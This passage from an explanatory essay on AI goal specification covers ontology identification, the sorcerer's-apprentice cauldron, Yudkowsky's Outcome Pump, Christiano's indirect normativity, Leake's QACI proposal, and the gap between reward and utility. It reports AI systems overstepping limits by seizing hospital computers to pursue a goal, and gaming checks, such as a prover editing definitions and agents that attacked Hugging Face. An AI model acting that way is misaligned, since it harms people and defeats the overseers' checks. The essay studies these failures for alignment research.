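Carbon-14 is a hard case for such a translation. It has six protons and eight neutrons, so it bonds like ordinary carbon but weighs almost exactly as much as ordinary nitrogen. The best translation maps it to "carbon", and it keeps its value, if the old model mostly recorded how atoms bond, but maps it to "nitrogen", which is worth nothing, if the model mostly recorded weights. If the translation maps it to carbon with probability 0.7, its utility is 0.7. The formula always produces a utility, but the programmer might not agree with it.

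*Ontology identification* compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, and a chimpanzee has some of the parts of one. Redefining "person" in terms of those parts means deciding how much chimpanzees matter, which is a moral question. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose a method could find our concepts in a machine's model using only people's answers to factual questions. If finding them requires understanding our values, it is unclear where the information about those values came from. One reader answers that it came from assuming that the concept being identified has a true boundary.

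The agent could ask its programmers when it isn't sure what counts as diamond, but it would have to find them in the new model first, and "programmer" may be as hard to translate as "carbon". Its designers could instead allow only models that represent causes explicitly, so that the utility function can refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This could still fail if the best such model simulates some other kind of program.

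The agent could run into this problem without discovering new physics. It might find a more efficient way to store crystals in memory, and the objects that its utility function counts would disappear. The goal of proving Goldbach's conjecture is much less vulnerable to this. The function still has to recognize ink or magnetic charges as text, but no discovery about matter changes which numbers are prime.

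### A cauldron and a burning building

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used an example from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse plays a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Filling a cauldron requires no advanced physics, and anyone can check the result by looking. Soares gave the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's utility function would also include −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000 if somebody dies, and much more.

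The broom fails for the same two reasons as the agent that seized the hospitals' computers, and neither has anything to do with mathematics. The broom's utility function leaves out nearly everything Mickey cares about. And if the broom is only 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can always raise its expected utility a little by adding more water.

However, a resource penalty is easier to set for filling the cauldron than for proving the conjecture. Suppose the broom can carry a few buckets, which uses 1 unit of resources and has a 0.99 chance of success, or divert a river, which uses 1,000 units and has a 0.9999 chance. With a penalty of k per unit, the buckets are the best plan for any k between about 0.00001 and 0.99. For the search for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the range was only 0.0247 to 0.03. A crude resource penalty can therefore work much better for an easy task. It still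 won't protect a cat in the broom's way, because hitting the cat uses no extra resources.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" describes a goal that people can't state. A person owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. His mother is trapped in a burning building, so he tells it to favor futures in which her body is far from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear.

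He could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries. He could rule out injuries, but she might escape unhurt because the explosion threw a firefighter out of her way. Each addition excludes one bad outcome, and nobody has a complete list of them. The cauldron's owner could at least say what "full" means. Here, even "rescue" includes many conditions he has never put into words, although he would recognize a rescue if he saw one. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes a person's whole morality.

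That conclusion depends on how widely the device searches. A few words are usually enough when people ask firefighters for help, partly because firefighters share most of the caller's values and partly because they choose from a small set of familiar actions. The Outcome Pump has no values and searches everything that physics permits. A device that could only send a firefighter up a ladder would need far fewer conditions.

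### What a pessimist and an optimist can conclude

The theorem was easy to state. The danger came from giving the goal of proving it to an agent that compares all the actions open to it in the world. A confined search program with the same exact goal has no reason to seize computers, though it is too weak to prove a serious theorem. The trouble with the theorem goal therefore doesn't show that no goal can be specified safely.

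For that kind of agent, most of the pessimist's argument carries over. The hospital example would work equally well if the goal were to find a cure, build a bridge or fill a cauldron. If the goal involves diamonds instead of a theorem, the agent must also identify diamonds in its model of the world as that model changes. But a famous conjecture is an extreme case, because honest work on it has so little chance of success. Many useful tasks are more like filling a cauldron, where honest work is much more likely to succeed.

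The optimist argues that a useful narrow goal doesn't require a theory of human values. cousin_it used the airplane to make this argument, and he was right that its designer doesn't need to know that people dislike boredom. An airplane design also shares some of the conjecture's advantages. A program can deliver the design as text, and engineers can examine it and test it in simulations before anyone builds it.

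The goal of designing a "fast and efficient" airplane lacks an exact success condition. It leaves out noise, cabin pressure, and what happens when a bird hits the engine. Engineers and regulators have lists of such requirements, many of which they learned from accidents. A narrow goal can therefore rely on a list of things people care about, without a theory of why they care. But the list covers only the ways airplanes go wrong, so it won't help if the program can also consider actions such as bribing the inspector.

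Readers of cousin_it's post disagreed in their answers to his question about the two instructions. One thought the two were about equally hard to formalize. Another agreed that staying in a box is probably easier to formalize than what all of humanity wants, but suspected that the Riemann hypothesis might be undecidable and suggested a time limit. A third called the hypothesis a special case because it is purely mathematical, and expected real-world problems to need more of Yudkowsky's approach.

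The most important reply was that a harmless prover doesn't protect anyone from other AI systems, because another group can still build a machine that gets out of its box. According to this reply, people can either try to stop everyone from building dangerous AI, which would take a worldwide law that nobody can enforce, or build a powerful and beneficial AI first. Another reader added that the aim had always been a machine that people could trust to build the future on its own, not just one that doesn't kill people.

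cousin_it asked how much a programmer must formalize to make one machine safe, but these replies concern what would make the world safe. A prover could be harmless and still not achieve that. It might help somewhat with protection, for example by proving that a piece of software has no security holes.

Readers also disagreed about whether a machine could be useful enough without being dangerous. One argued that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably be capable enough to be dangerous. Another replied that computers already helped to design airplanes without any danger, while almost nobody had made progress on machines that understand the world and try to take it over. That evidence is now much weaker, because general-purpose language models can both write proofs and navigate other people's computer networks. A prover built from one can have broad abilities even if its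 task is narrow.

### Christiano's hypothetical person

Someone who can't write down her goal could define it as whatever she would choose after thinking about it long enough under good conditions. The EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity* applies that term to attempts to specify an AI's values through something like the judgment of an idealized rational agent. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good the author would judge it after idealized reflection.

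Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a mathematical definition. It has four steps:

1. Collect brain-scan data from one person, and let H be the simplest mathematical model that explains the data.
2. Let T be an idealized computer with unlimited memory and speed, which H can use through a terminal.
3. Let H and T interact for as long as H needs. H can create a pleasant place to work, simulate colleagues, and study ethics with them.
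4. H finally outputs a number between 0 and 1, perhaps by writing a program that calculates it. U is that number.

Nobody has to run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), which criticizes the proposal, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. The definition is exact, but n is very hard to work out. The goal is therefore as exact as that of proving Goldbach's conjecture, but there is no easy way to check whether it has been achieved.

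An AI's choice can partly determine a number even when the number's definition already fixes its value, as in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem. The people in the hypothetical world can simulate worlds that contain the AI, look at what it does, and choose the number accordingly. They might output 0.9 if it found an illuminating proof on its own machines and 0 if it took over a hospital's machines. The proposal therefore relies on the same unfinished decision theory, and Christiano acknowledged that this part was sketchy.

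The first step may not isolate a person at all. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of someone's behavior may essentially be that description of the whole universe. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that any practical model of a brain leaves things out, and that each omission is a hidden moral choice. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but it may also help them sympathize with others who are hungry.

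The person in the third step may not do what the programmer hopes. In the discussion of Christiano's summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, readers suggested that someone with unlimited computing power might simulate attractive company and put off the task forever. The simulated people might also be selfish and make the AI serve them instead of people in the real world. Christiano agreed that values could change along the way. For instance, people who realized they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter.

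The AI might also be unable to work out enough about U. Christiano argued that it could form sound beliefs about U without calculating it exactly. Humans can predict that the person would disapprove of torture, so an AI that reasons at least as well could too. A critic replied with a modified definition that replaces the brain-scan data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition first searches every possible data set for the one that matches the hash, then continues as before, so it picks out the same person and the same U. Humans who know where the hash came from can still predict that torture would score badly, but the AI can't infer this from the definition.

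Christiano answered that the AI could ask people or borrow their models of one another. The critic asked how that would work when nobody can formalize what "torture" means. The original definition does contain the data, so the AI has something to start from, but the hash example shows that an exact definition doesn't guarantee useful knowledge of the goal. Until the AI has that knowledge, it also has a reason to acquire computers to study U, and it could do a lot of harm before learning that the person would have objected.

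*An argument against indirect normativity* mentions a further objection, which cousin_it found and Christiano agreed was serious. The post doesn't state the objection because it drew on ideas the forum had banned, about blackmail by future AIs, so outsiders can't judge it. One reply warns that a distant attacker could use threats to take control of a badly designed AI. Another questions whether blackmail is anything more than hard bargaining with a stronger opponent.

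Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that didn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he never called it an adequate solution. He later said newer ideas had mostly replaced the model of a person in a box, and he preferred indirect instructions, such as asking people what they want when the time comes.

### The question-answer counterfactual interval

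Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), replaces the brain model with a real event. The AI generates a large file of random data, called the question, and sends it to a user. She thinks for a day and sends back a file, called the answer. The AI begins to pursue a goal only after this exchange, and the goal depends on what she would have answered if the question had been different.

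The random file makes the event easy to locate, because the same long string of bits is very unlikely to occur elsewhere by chance. In the imagined version of that day, the file instead contains a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". If one day isn't enough, the user can write down her progress and ask for another day, in which the file contains her notes. This can repeat until one of her answers is a finished piece of mathematics.

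Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define the calculation roughly as follows:

1. Consider every universe that a quantum version of a universal computer could produce, with a weight for each possible starting state.
2. Look for pairs of short programs, f and g. The program f splits a state of the world into the question file and everything else. The program g puts a different file of the same length in its place.
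3. Use g to insert the new question, and let the universe run on from there.
4. Find the user's answer in the resulting future, read it as mathematics, and evaluate it. If it is valid, it gives every action a score between 0 and 1.
5. Combine the scores from all the universes and locations, and have the AI look for the action with the highest result.

If uᵢ is the scoring function from location i and wᵢ is the weight of that location, a simple version of the last step is

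Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(a)

A pair of programs gets more weight if it is simple and fast, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the real one. Most pairs will return garbage, but *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* expresses the hope that the correct readings will produce a signal strong enough to beat the noise. Suppose 1% of the weight belongs to readings that find the real answer and 99% to readings that return random bits. If only one in a billion of the random results is a valid scoring function, nearly all the weight on valid scoring functions comes from readings that find the real answer.

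An adversary could do more damage than noise by planting a file that looks like an answer. Leake and Persson therefore favor matching states close in time to the original event. They also require each answer to begin with a signature, a string of 2³¹ bits (about 268 megabytes) computed from the answer and the question. Computing the signature must take a lot of work, so that a short program like f can't generate a fake answer and sign it with little computation.

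QACI has an advantage over Christiano's version. The actual day is over before the AI starts pursuing its goal, so the AI can't pressure the user into giving an easily satisfied answer. The proposal may also reduce the problem that diamonds raise. Orthogonal, Leake's research organization, replied in the discussion of *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* that making diamonds is a harder problem than alignment. A definition of diamond has to remain valid under any change in physics, whereas QACI only has to find files that are causally connected to a human.

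Finding the file doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. The user has to turn her values into mathematics, and a mistake she makes one day can carry over to every later day in the chain. The AI also has to predict what she would write, which it can't observe. Nobody can test its prediction by running a checker, and as the hash example suggests, an AI could have the exact definition and still know little about the definition's result.

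Leake and Persson believed that they had filled in most of the critical details of their definition, but they still had to fully specify the signature function and decide how to combine the scores. They considered a bargaining method instead of an average, partly to prevent threats between the scoring functions. A finished definition would be only half of the plan in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023). The other half, which remains to be built, is an AI that takes a formal goal as input and chooses actions that pursue it.

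### Systems that nobody gave a utility function

All of these examples assume that a programmer writes a utility function and the machine maximizes it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes this assumption explicit. It sets aside reinforcement learners and considers a future architecture whose utility function assigns values to states of affairs. Developers have since built the most capable systems without writing a utility function into the code. They train a neural network to predict text and then adjust it with rewards for good answers.

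Unlike a utility function, a reward determines which behaviors become more likely during training. Once people are using the model, it may not receive any reward. Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, argued in a 2022 post, "Reward is not the optimization target," that trained systems therefore needn't want reward. A system rewarded for proving theorems might come to care about theorems, about pleasing its users, or about nothing in particular.

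The usual reply is that any agent with consistent enough preferences behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. That is true, but we can't infer from it what the function is or whether it resembles anything the trainers wrote. The reply is stronger for a system that plans far ahead and adjusts its plans when something blocks them, because the argument about acquiring resources requires only that behavior.

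For trained systems, the examples are more directly useful as warnings about rewards. If trainers reward a robot whenever a camera shows a full cauldron, they have left flooding out of the reward, just as Mickey left it out of his goal. They are also rewarding an image of a full cauldron rather than the full cauldron itself, which is the observation problem again. Meituan's prover learned to edit definitions because its trainers' check had a gap.

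But a gap in a reward doesn't always have the same effect as a gap in a utility function. An ideal maximizer considers every available action, so it finds the gap at once. Training can reinforce only what the system tries. If a prover stumbles on a cheat once in a million attempts, and training consists of 100,000 attempts, there is about a 10% chance that the cheat ever appears. With 100 million attempts, the cheat would appear about 100 times at that rate, and each success makes it more likely to appear again. So the larger the training run, the more likely the system is to find and exploit the gap, as an ideal maximizer would.

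Trained systems can also go wrong in ways one wouldn't predict from the trainers' reward. For instance, METR's finding about the agents that attacked Hugging Face suggests that a system can come to care about the scoring rule even though nobody wrote that goal into it.

The burning building example also looks different for a language model trained on many accounts of fires. If someone asks it how to get his mother out, it won't suggest blowing up the gas main, even though nobody wrote down what a rescue is. People who share Yudkowsky's concern reply that knowing what someone wants is different from acting on it, and that his essay was about how much a wish has to contain, however well the machine understands people. Both points can be true. What the model learns from text makes the goal easier to describe, but trainers still have to make the model pursue it, and they check this mostly by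 looking at its behavior.

The same change makes Christiano's and Leake's definitions difficult to use. A trainer can't reward a model for raising the number that H would output, because nobody can calculate that number for even one answer. She can include the definition in the model's instructions, but the model will respond to it as it does to any other text, according to its training.
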